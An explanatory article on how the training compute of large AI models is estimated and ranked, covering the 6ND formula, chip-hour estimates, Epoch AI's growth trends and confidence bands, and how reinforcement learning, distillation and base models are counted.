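# What counts as the largest AI training run: reinforcement learning, distillation and unreleased models

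## What is a training run, and how is its compute estimated?

Training a large AI model means adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve, which takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications on specialised chips. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number is the model's training compute. Researchers use that total to compare models built years apart on different hardware. By the usual estimate, the training compute of the largest runs grows four- to fivefold each year.

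Which run is the largest depends on the counting rule. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, named Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described it as OpenAI's largest training project so far, with more than 100,000 chips in its first stage, but gave no figure in FLOP. Even with full logs from both companies, the ranking could still depend on whether one adds reinforcement learning to the first stage, whether a model's total includes the compute of the model that taught it, and whether unreleased models count.

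"Training compute" normally means the compute used in the final training run, which directly produced a named model, and excludes the experiments that preceded it. Including those experiments can reverse a comparison between models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

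### The stages of training

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage. The model learns to predict a large body of text or other data, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts (known as rollouts), and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger one. Everything after pre-training is called post-training.

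Present-day models combine these stages in different ways. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model trained on AMD chips, lists pre-training, "mid-training", an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning, learning from preferences between answers, and finally RL combined with distillation from several teachers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a less direct process for its 2026 flagship, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). After pre-training, it used fine-tuning and RL to make separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. Anyone who wants one compute figure for DeepSeek-V4 has to decide whether to include the specialists' training.

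### Counting the operations

When a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of data, the arithmetic is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The "6ND" formula estimates a training run's compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the 6 as 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass plus 4 for the backward pass. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. For each layer, the software computes how the error changes with the layer's parameters, which it needs to adjust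 them, and how the error changes with the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

The two-to-one ratio has exceptions. Epoch AI worked through the equations, compared them with operation counts from small test networks, and found ratios from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer has no earlier layer to send an error to, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass. Adjusting the parameters also takes some compute, which matters when the software adjusts them after every few examples. Both effects are small in a large language model. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, processed 4 million tokens per adjustment, according to Epoch AI's database. The forward and backward passes therefore took 24 million FLOP per parameter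 for each adjustment, while the adjustment itself takes about 18 FLOP per parameter with Adam, a common method.

6ND also has a more serious omission. It leaves out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text. This part grows with the length of the text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as 12 × layers × model width × text length for each token. It is small in ordinary pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, puts it at about 2% of the total. It would be much larger for training on very long documents.

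In a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of *active* parameters, those used to process a given token. The model divides many of its layers into parallel blocks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them, so parameters in the other blocks add nothing to the compute for that token.

DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from DeepSeek, makes a good worked example because the company published nearly everything an estimate needs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

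6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. The same calculation for the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both totals cover only pre-training. Leaving out post-training makes little difference for DeepSeek-V3, because it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports. The DeepSeek-V4 total excludes the compute used to train the specialist models and to distill them into the final model.

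### Counting chips and hours

Companies that keep their models' size secret sometimes talk about their hardware, and then a different formula applies:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip can perform, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips across the network, and because the work rarely divides evenly among thousands of chips. The 100,000 chips behind GPT-6 Astra give only the first term of the formula.

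Utilisation, the useful share of the chips' peak speed, is usually the weak point of the estimate. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, but its analysis of research and training compute assumed 15–35% for pre-training and less for RL. Even with a new generation of Nvidia chips, the Beam team reached only 21% in steady running during pre-training, or 18% on average including warm-up after restarts, and 13.7% in mid-training. Assuming 40% for Beam's pre-training would have overstated its compute by more than a factor of two. Measured values are also scarce, and Epoch AI's database has a utilisation figure for only 63 of its 3,731 models.

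Utilisation is also a somewhat ambiguous measure. Chips often calculate an intermediate result twice because storing it would take too much memory. A hardware counter registers both calculations, while 6ND includes only one. Epoch AI prefers the measure that excludes repeats, and the Beam team uses it too.

When both methods are possible, they can agree closely. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI multiplies 1.72 million chip-hours by the chip's peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 40%, and gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The operation count, 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 9% higher. If Epoch AI had assumed a utilisation of 30%, the gap would have been about 45%. Epoch AI prefers the operation count because the hardware method tends to require a guess about utilisation.

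DeepSeek-V3 is less tidy. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, or 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, and Epoch AI uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the H800 in 16-bit arithmetic. At a utilisation of 30%:

(9.59 × 10⁹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's range of 15–35% gives estimates from 1.4 to 3.3 × 10²⁴. The operation count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is at the very top of these estimates, partly because 16-bit arithmetic is the wrong assumption for this model.

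### Why the number format matters

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them less precise but speeds up arithmetic on chips built for it. Most recent training has used a 16-bit format, BF16, but DeepSeek did much of DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, FP8. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H800, multiply matrices twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, according to an online tutorial, *FP8 Training (DeepSeek-V3 Recipe)*. Doubling the peak speed raises the hardware range for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.8 to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the operation count falls more comfortably within it. That count implies that the run achieved about 35% of the 16-bit peak or about 17% of the 8-bit peak, though neither percentage is exact because the run mixed formats.

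Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the lower precision of the 8-bit result could justify a discount. This rule keeps the operation count simple because 6ND describes the same multiplications and additions whichever format the chip uses. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is therefore 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in either format. But a hardware-based estimate doubles if the assumed format changes from 16 to 8 bits while the chips, hours and assumed utilisation stay the same.

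Some of that doubling is real, because the chips do perform more operations per hour. But the same tutorial puts the saving in total training time at a factor of about 1.5, not 2, so an estimate that combines the 8-bit peak with a utilisation rate from 16-bit runs will be roughly a third too high. Outsiders often don't know which format a run used. Researchers could identify it for only 272 of the 837 notable models in Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), and many of the rest were recent and high-profile. They expected FP8 to become standard by around 2028 if past patterns of adoption held. During such a changeover, a company's runs can grow in FLOP without using more chips or taking more time.

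### Working back from benchmark scores

When outsiders know neither a closed model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable, as does separate evidence about the developer's resources. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models that used compute about as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficiently.

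Such estimates are useless for studying how capability depends on compute, because each model's compute figure is inferred from its benchmark score. Plotting the two against each other would mostly reproduce the curve used to make the estimates. The estimates can also distort trends. If a laboratory found a way to get the same performance from half the compute, this method would tend to overestimate the size of the run. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that users can filter them out, and advises excluding them from any analysis of benchmarks against compute.

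### How far the figures can be trusted

Epoch AI gives its compute estimates one of three confidence labels. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident" estimates, 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". An estimate is labelled Confident when the developer reports the figure directly or leaves out only the utilisation, and Likely when more information is missing. Epoch AI's example of a Likely estimate is MedBERT, a small medical model whose developers did not report the number format or how they used the chip, which could shift the total by a factor of 4. Speculative estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for inputs such as training time and hardware. The GPT-4 estimate, which is based on second-hand reporting, is Speculative.

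These bands are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. Suppose two runs are estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, both rated Confident. Their intervals run from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ and from 8 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁶, so most of each lies inside the other. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a reasonable simplification), the bands imply the following odds.

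| Label on both estimates | Chance that the higher estimate is the larger run, if it is 2x higher | The same, if it is 3x higher | Gap needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (within 3x) | 77% | 88% | about 5x |
| Likely (within 10x) | 64% | 71% | about 26x |
| Speculative (within 31x) | 59% | 64% | about 130x |

If one training run's compute estimate is twice another's and both are rated Speculative, the first run is only slightly more likely than not to be the larger. If both are rated Confident, there is still nearly a one-in-four chance that the order is wrong. When compute grows four to five times a year, a threefold error equals eight or nine months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals more than two years.

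A ranking of two runs is more likely to be right when both estimates rely on the same guess. If an analyst assumes 35% utilisation for two runs on similar clusters and the true figure for both is 20%, both totals are too high by the same factor and their order stays the same. This helps most when comparing successive models from one company, and much less when comparing models from companies that disclose different things. The comparison at the top of the list is of the second kind. Epoch AI says its Grok 4 figure rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and that the uncertainty is significant.

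## Where does the four-to-five-times trend come from, and what does it count?

Errors in individual compute estimates affect a growth rate less than a ranking, because a trend line is fitted to many models and the errors partly cancel. In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted trend lines to 333 compute estimates for notable models from 2010 onwards and concluded that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year. A 2022 analysis had found a similar rate using 98 estimates.

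Epoch AI defined "notable" fairly loosely, counting any model that had a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a new best result on a recognised benchmark, had historical importance, or was widely used. For each group of models, it plotted compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate. It then refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data to get an interval for that rate.

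| Group of models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models, recent | about mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

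These are 90% intervals, although Epoch AI labels the last one 90% in one place and 80% in another. They show how much each rate depends on which models are in the sample. They don't account for a bias that changes over time, for instance if estimates run higher, relative to the true values, for recent closed models than for older open ones.

In this study, a frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The ranking includes all models released up to that point, so a company's older models stay in the top ten until larger models displace them.

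The 9.5x rate for language models mostly reflects catching up. They started small and reached the size of the largest models in other fields around mid-2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3. Fitting a single line to the running top ten language models gives growth of 10x a year, but letting the slope change in 2020 gives 5x a year after that. "Four to five" therefore summarizes several fits to different groups and periods.

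### How far the result depends on definitions

Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, but the size of the slowdown depends on whether two Go-playing systems are counted. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used most of their training compute to simulate games for training data. Epoch AI excluded them as outliers and estimated growth of 4.2x a year since 2018. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3x, because very high values near the start of the period flatten the trend line.

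Those two entries have since changed a great deal. In a table that Epoch AI had online in November 2026, AlphaGo Zero stands at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a Google translation system from 2016. A system of that size could not have distorted the trend in 2024, so Epoch AI must have cut the estimate heavily. The table includes no explanation, but Epoch AI may have left the simulated games out of the count. If so, how reinforcement learning was counted was already affecting the frontier trend before anyone used it to train a language model on a large scale.

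The growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. Before 2024, Epoch AI identified large models by how far their training compute was above the average for their time. Applying that rule to the new data gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, compared with 5.3x for the running top ten. Epoch AI preferred the running list because very small models and single outliers affect it less. The length of the list had little effect, with the rate staying between 5.15x and 5.44x for every length from five to twenty models.

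Growth estimates are much less stable for small groups of models. Training compute for OpenAI's top models grew 5.3x a year, with an interval from 2.5x to 10.2x. Counting only its flagship GPT models, which leaves five data points, gives 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4x to 63x.

Epoch AI checked the trend by projecting forwards from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x to 5x a year would have put the largest model at 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. It would have put the largest model at 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, when Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

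The match is good, but both models were in the data used to calculate the growth rates. With data only up to June 2020, the rate was 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. At those rates, the largest model of December 2023 would have used between about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true value is within that range, but the upper end is 15 times the lower end.

### The present figure

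Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of 5x a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, for language models that were among the five largest at release. In September, Epoch AI gave the same rate with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its *AI scaling* page, which lists recent work and showed a database update of 24 November, included no later revision.

The dashboard also gives total growth since 2020 as about 10,000-fold. At 5x a year, that much growth takes 5.7 years, so a count starting in January 2020 would end in autumn 2025. By November 2026, the same rate would give about 60,000-fold growth. It seems more likely that the fit includes few or no models from the past year than that someone rounded loosely.

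In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) still defined the frontier as the top ten models, but by late November Epoch AI's *Records* defined it as the top five. Judging by the 2024 tests, this change should hardly affect the slope. A separate Epoch AI fit to frontier models in all fields since 2018 gave growth of 4.2x a year, with no significant difference between lists of five, ten and fifteen models.

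The difference between "four" and "five" comes mainly from the choice of field and starting date. Growth was about 4.2x a year across all fields since 2018, and about 5x a year for language models since 2020. Some of the extra growth in the second figure may come from the end of language models' catch-up phase, which Epoch AI could date only to between April 2019 and December 2021.

In the same all-fields fit, the growth came from three sources. Each year, chips became about 1.4 times faster, developers used about 1.7 times as many of them, and runs lasted about 1.5 times as long. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to maintain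 the overall rate.

For all notable models, Epoch AI gives a growth rate of 4.4x a year in a headline and 4.7x, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, in the results table on the same page. Both are higher than the 2024 figure of 4.1x, and a change in the definition of "notable" may explain part of the rise. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now lists a citation threshold of 5,000, and a model can also qualify if its training cost more than a million dollars or 1% of the most expensive run to date, whichever is greater. Nearly all models that expensive are recent, so the cost rule adds high points at the recent end of the graph and steepens the line. The rule doesn't steepen the frontier trend in this way, because that trend already selects models by compute.

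### What the database adds up

Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as the total of "pretrain + finetune". This sum weights every FLOP equally, so a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning that greatly improves a model's mathematics counts the same as one spent on the ten-trillionth token of web text. Epoch AI has pointed out elsewhere that different kinds of training yield different amounts of capability for the same compute.

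The total also includes the compute of any existing base model that the developer built on, so two entries can contain the same pre-training run. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by further training the DeepSeek-V3 base model. Epoch AI's table gives estimates of 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the two models together, not the 7.4 × 10²⁴ obtained by adding the entries. If xAI built Grok 4 on the base model of Grok 3, the same applies to those two entries, and the difference between their totals is the compute used for new training.

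Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes training compute as the total including pre-training and any base model, but says fine-tuning compute goes in its own column, which makes the rule harder to interpret. The column could show part of the total or hold compute that the total omits. The second reading would contradict the "pretrain + finetune" definition.

The entries favour the first reading. DeepSeek-R1's figure is higher than its base model's, as expected if the total includes later training. Minerva, a mathematical model that Google made by further training its PaLM model, also has a higher figure than PaLM, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 2.5 × 10²⁴. Adding the two columns together would therefore count the fine-tuning twice.

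In practice, the column is little help in separating the stages, because Epoch AI has filled it in for only 260 of 3,731 models, while 709 have a recorded base model. When an analyst calculates the total from parameters and pre-training tokens alone, the total omits post-training, even if the definition requires it. The training time column excludes time spent on a previously published base model, though training compute includes that model's FLOP. Multiplying a fine-tuned model's chip count, training hours and chip speed can therefore give a much smaller number than the recorded total.

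As written, the definition excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data. When a developer uses one model to write training text for another, the second model's total includes only the compute for training on that text. Writing the text is neither pre-training nor fine-tuning of the second model, and the first model is not the second's base model.

Epoch AI gives a model an entry only if there is reliable documentation that the model exists and that someone trained it. When a model family has several sizes or versions, Epoch AI prefers the one with the most compute. The model doesn't have to be publicly released. An earlier Epoch AI list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP included Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model, while Meta was still training it.

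Only 1,429 of the 3,731 documented models have a figure for training compute, and the rest cannot affect the trend. The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP named OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as probable members but gave no compute estimates for them. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from benchmark scores was unsuitable for them because reasoning models also use a lot of extra computation when they answer. If a growing share of the largest runs produces models like these, a trend fitted to the remaining models could miss a slowdown or an acceleration.

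### Why the trend can rise while the record stands still

A top-five trend measures growth among large models and is easily confused with growth in the single largest run. The largest runs form a record series, in which each model used more compute than any before it. A hypothetical field with three companies shows how much the two measures can differ. In this example, a model counts as frontier if it is among the three largest at release, and compute is in arbitrary units.

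| Company | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | no new model | no new model |
| B | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Record so far | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All seven models qualify as frontier models, and a straight-line fit on a logarithmic scale gives growth of 4.2x a year, even though the record hasn't moved. If B and C catch up with A in year 4, at 100 units each, the fit through all nine models still gives 3.1x a year, after three years without any growth in the record. The slope falls towards 1x only as more flat years accumulate.

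In Epoch AI's table, the gap between the largest and fifth-largest models is wide enough for this to happen. Grok 4 is the largest, at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, is fifth, at 5.0 × 10²⁵. A developer could use just over a tenth of Grok 4's compute and still enter the top five. Tenfold growth takes 1.4 years at 5x a year, so followers could keep the trend going for more than a year without anyone passing Grok 4. Some catching up of this kind is to be expected. Epoch AI extrapolated from past trends that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and the first in its data to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025.

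The 2024 stability tests don't settle the matter, because the shortest list with reported results had five models, while a record series tracks only the single largest model at any time. The closest published analysis, by Lohn in 2023, kept only models within 10% of the previous record. According to Epoch AI, Lohn found that growth slowed after about 2017. Epoch AI considers that definition more sensitive to outliers than its own, which is fair, since one mistaken entry can exclude every later model until someone builds a larger one.

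The record for the largest training run also rises in uneven jumps, so a year without a new record is weak evidence of a slowdown. The largest run stood at about 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the release of PaLM in April 2022 until GPT-4 came out eleven months later, with eight times as much compute. A growth rate measured from GPT-4 will look slower than one measured from PaLM because it starts just after a jump.

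### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI's November 2026 table and its earlier list give these figures for the record holders:

| Model | Developer and release | November 2026 table (FLOP) | Earlier list (FLOP), with its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵, low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵, low-precision |
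| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶, high-precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | no entry |

GPT-4 Turbo is estimated at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 5% more than GPT-4, so strictly it belongs between the first two, but the estimates are too imprecise for that difference to matter. The labels in the earlier list come from an older scheme. Under the current one, Epoch AI rates the GPT-4 figure Speculative. It gives Grok 4 no label in the table or in its September summary.

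The earlier estimate for Grok 3 was 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made Grok 4 only 9% larger. The revised estimate widens that gap to 43%, although nothing about either run has changed. The estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after Grok 3, changed much more, from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The older figure seems to come from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5, so the GPT-4.5 correction, a factor of 3.3, is within the expected range of error.

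Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, based on what it knew of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. The H100 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H800, so those hours would give 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full utilisation. To reach a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would have needed 57% utilisation, above the typical 30–50%. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, it would have needed only about 29% of the 8-bit peak. With 16-bit arithmetic and typical utilisation, the total would be 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

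None of this casts much doubt on the order of Grok 3 and Grok 4, because Epoch AI derived one estimate from the other. The lead over GPT-4.5 is less certain. If the estimates are correct, the record for training compute rose 24-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or about 3.9x a year, slightly below the top-five trend.

In its September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than fourteen months after the model's release. The previous record, set by Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had lasted just as long before Grok 3 raised it sevenfold. The database can't easily show whether OpenAI has already set a new record with GPT-6 Astra, because it can count a run as a record only once someone has given a figure for the run's compute.

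## Should reinforcement learning count, and how much of it is there?

Counting reinforcement learning (RL) made little difference until late 2024. Before then, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so leaving out post-training lowered a total by about 1%. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Ten months later, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Taken literally, the chart means that leaving out RL would halve the total for the largest known run.

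### What one step costs

An RL run repeats its cycle of attempts, scoring and adjustment hundreds or thousands of times, with a batch of problems each time. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on combining benchmark scores, describes the compute this takes in an appendix. For each problem, the model generates K attempts, or rollouts, of G tokens each, and the software then updates the model on all K × G tokens.

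Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOP for a model with N active parameters. Learning from a token takes a forward and a backward pass, or about 6N, the same as in pre-training:

RL compute ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens used in updates)

When the update uses every token, the compute is 8N per token, a third more than in pre-training. Often the update uses fewer, because many methods can't improve the model with a problem's rollouts if they all get the same score, and developers discard them. A run that discards half its tokens uses 5N per generated token. Some methods also pass each rollout through an unchanged copy of the model, to stop the new version from drifting too far, and this adds 2N. So even someone who knows the number of RL tokens can be wrong about the compute by a third or so.

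Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens in pre-training and 1 trillion in RL:

pre-training: 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

RL: 8 × (100 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

RL adds 9% to the operation count. It takes a larger share of the chips' time, because chips generate text inefficiently. At 30% utilisation for pre-training and 10% for RL, the RL stage takes about 27% as much chip time as pre-training.

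### Equal chip time is not equal compute

Generation is slow mostly because of memory. In pre-training, the model processes thousands of tokens of known text at once, so a chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory in many multiplications. In generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip must fetch the parameters again for every new token. Generating many rollouts at once lets the chip use each fetched parameter for all of them, but this works less well for long rollouts, which fill up the memory and finish at different times.

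A model's total size also affects how many chip-hours RL takes, although the operation count depends only on its active parameters. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) describes tests on Huawei's Ascend chips in which engineers removed experts from mixture-of-experts models to make smaller stand-ins for debugging. Cutting Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model from Alibaba, to 48 experts reduced the time for an RL step from 0.573 chip-hours to 0.255. If the stand-in still sent each token through as many experts as before, the operations per token hardly changed.

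Outsiders don't know what utilisation the leading companies achieve in RL. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a range of 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The table applies values from both ranges to the example above, keeping pre-training utilisation at 30%.

| Utilisation in RL | RL chip time in the example, relative to pre-training | RL operations relative to pre-training, if both stages take equal chip time |
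|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 67% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% |
| 5% | 53% | 17% |
| 1% | 267% | 3% |

A company that uses as much chip time for RL as for pre-training might therefore perform two-thirds as many operations in RL, or only 3% as many.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a rough check on these assumptions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the chip-hours for each stage of its development. Post-training for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, took 96,561 H100-hours, most of them for RL, and updated the model on about 18.7 billion tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, that is 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.4% of what the chips could have performed at their 16-bit peak. Counting discarded rollouts and attention over long texts would raise the percentage, but it would have to rise sevenfold to reach 10%.

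Much of the loss was waiting time, with the chips reserved for updates idle about 75% of the time. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the update that followed. The team had already worked hard on efficiency, and one of its measures, which kept chips busy when rollouts finished at different times, avoided an estimated 54% waste. A company with more engineers and newer chips can presumably do better, but the Olmo figure makes the low end of Denain and Wu's assumptions look realistic.

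### The cost of scoring

Scoring can take almost no compute or a substantial share of the run's total. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program compares the model's answer with the right one, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* treats the compute required as negligible. For essays, legal arguments or long coding tasks, developers often use another model as the judge, which may be one trained for the purpose, called a reward model.

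If the judge has as many active parameters as the model in training, reading each rollout once adds 2N per token, which raises the total from 8N to 10N. If the judge also writes reasoning half as long as the rollout, the total is 11N. A small judge adds much less compute, and grading each rollout several times adds more.

Training the reward model takes additional compute. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimates that a lab might generate millions of responses to train one. OpenAI's researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a reward model and a "universal verifier". Epoch AI's totals exclude ancillary uses of compute, which seem to include reward models.

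One could reasonably count the compute used for scoring but not the compute used to train the reward model. An RL run can't proceed without scores, so scoring is as much a part of it as generation. A reward model can be used in many runs, and adding its full training compute to each would count the same compute repeatedly. But a base model can also be used in many runs, and Epoch AI does include its training compute.

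Sometimes the judge comes from another company. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters made by further training an open model from Alibaba, using other open models as judges. Counting the judges' training would add compute that other companies had used for other purposes.

### Measured shares in open models

In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the pre-training compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, assuming that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 147,000 H800-hours for R1's RL training, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours for the base model.

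The two figures are inconsistent, because even at full 16-bit speed, 147,000 H800-hours give 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the run would have needed 57% utilisation, far more than Denain and Wu assume for RL. At 5–20% of the 16-bit peak, the hours give 2.6 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1–3% of pre-training, so the estimate of 2 trillion tokens was probably several times too high. The entries for R1 and V3 in Epoch AI's database still differ by 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so R1's total still seems to include the older estimate.

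| Model | Chip-hours after the base model | Share of the base model's chip-hours | Approximate share of its operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 (all post-training) | 0.2% | no estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 (RL) | 5% | 1–3% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 (RL) | no figure | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | no figure | no figure | under 0.01% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 32B | 7,128 (all post-training) | 0.6% | about 0.01% |
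| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 96,561 (mostly RL) | 8.6% | about 0.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | about 134,000 (RL) | about 12% | no estimate |

The chip-hours come from developers' own figures, and the shares of operations are estimates. Epoch AI estimated the shares for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an Nvidia model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The R1 estimate uses the 5–20% utilisation range, and the Olmo estimates use token counts for RL and an assumed 30% utilisation for the base model. For Olmo 3.1, the textbook reports four weeks on 200 chips, and the estimate assumes the same base model as Olmo 3.

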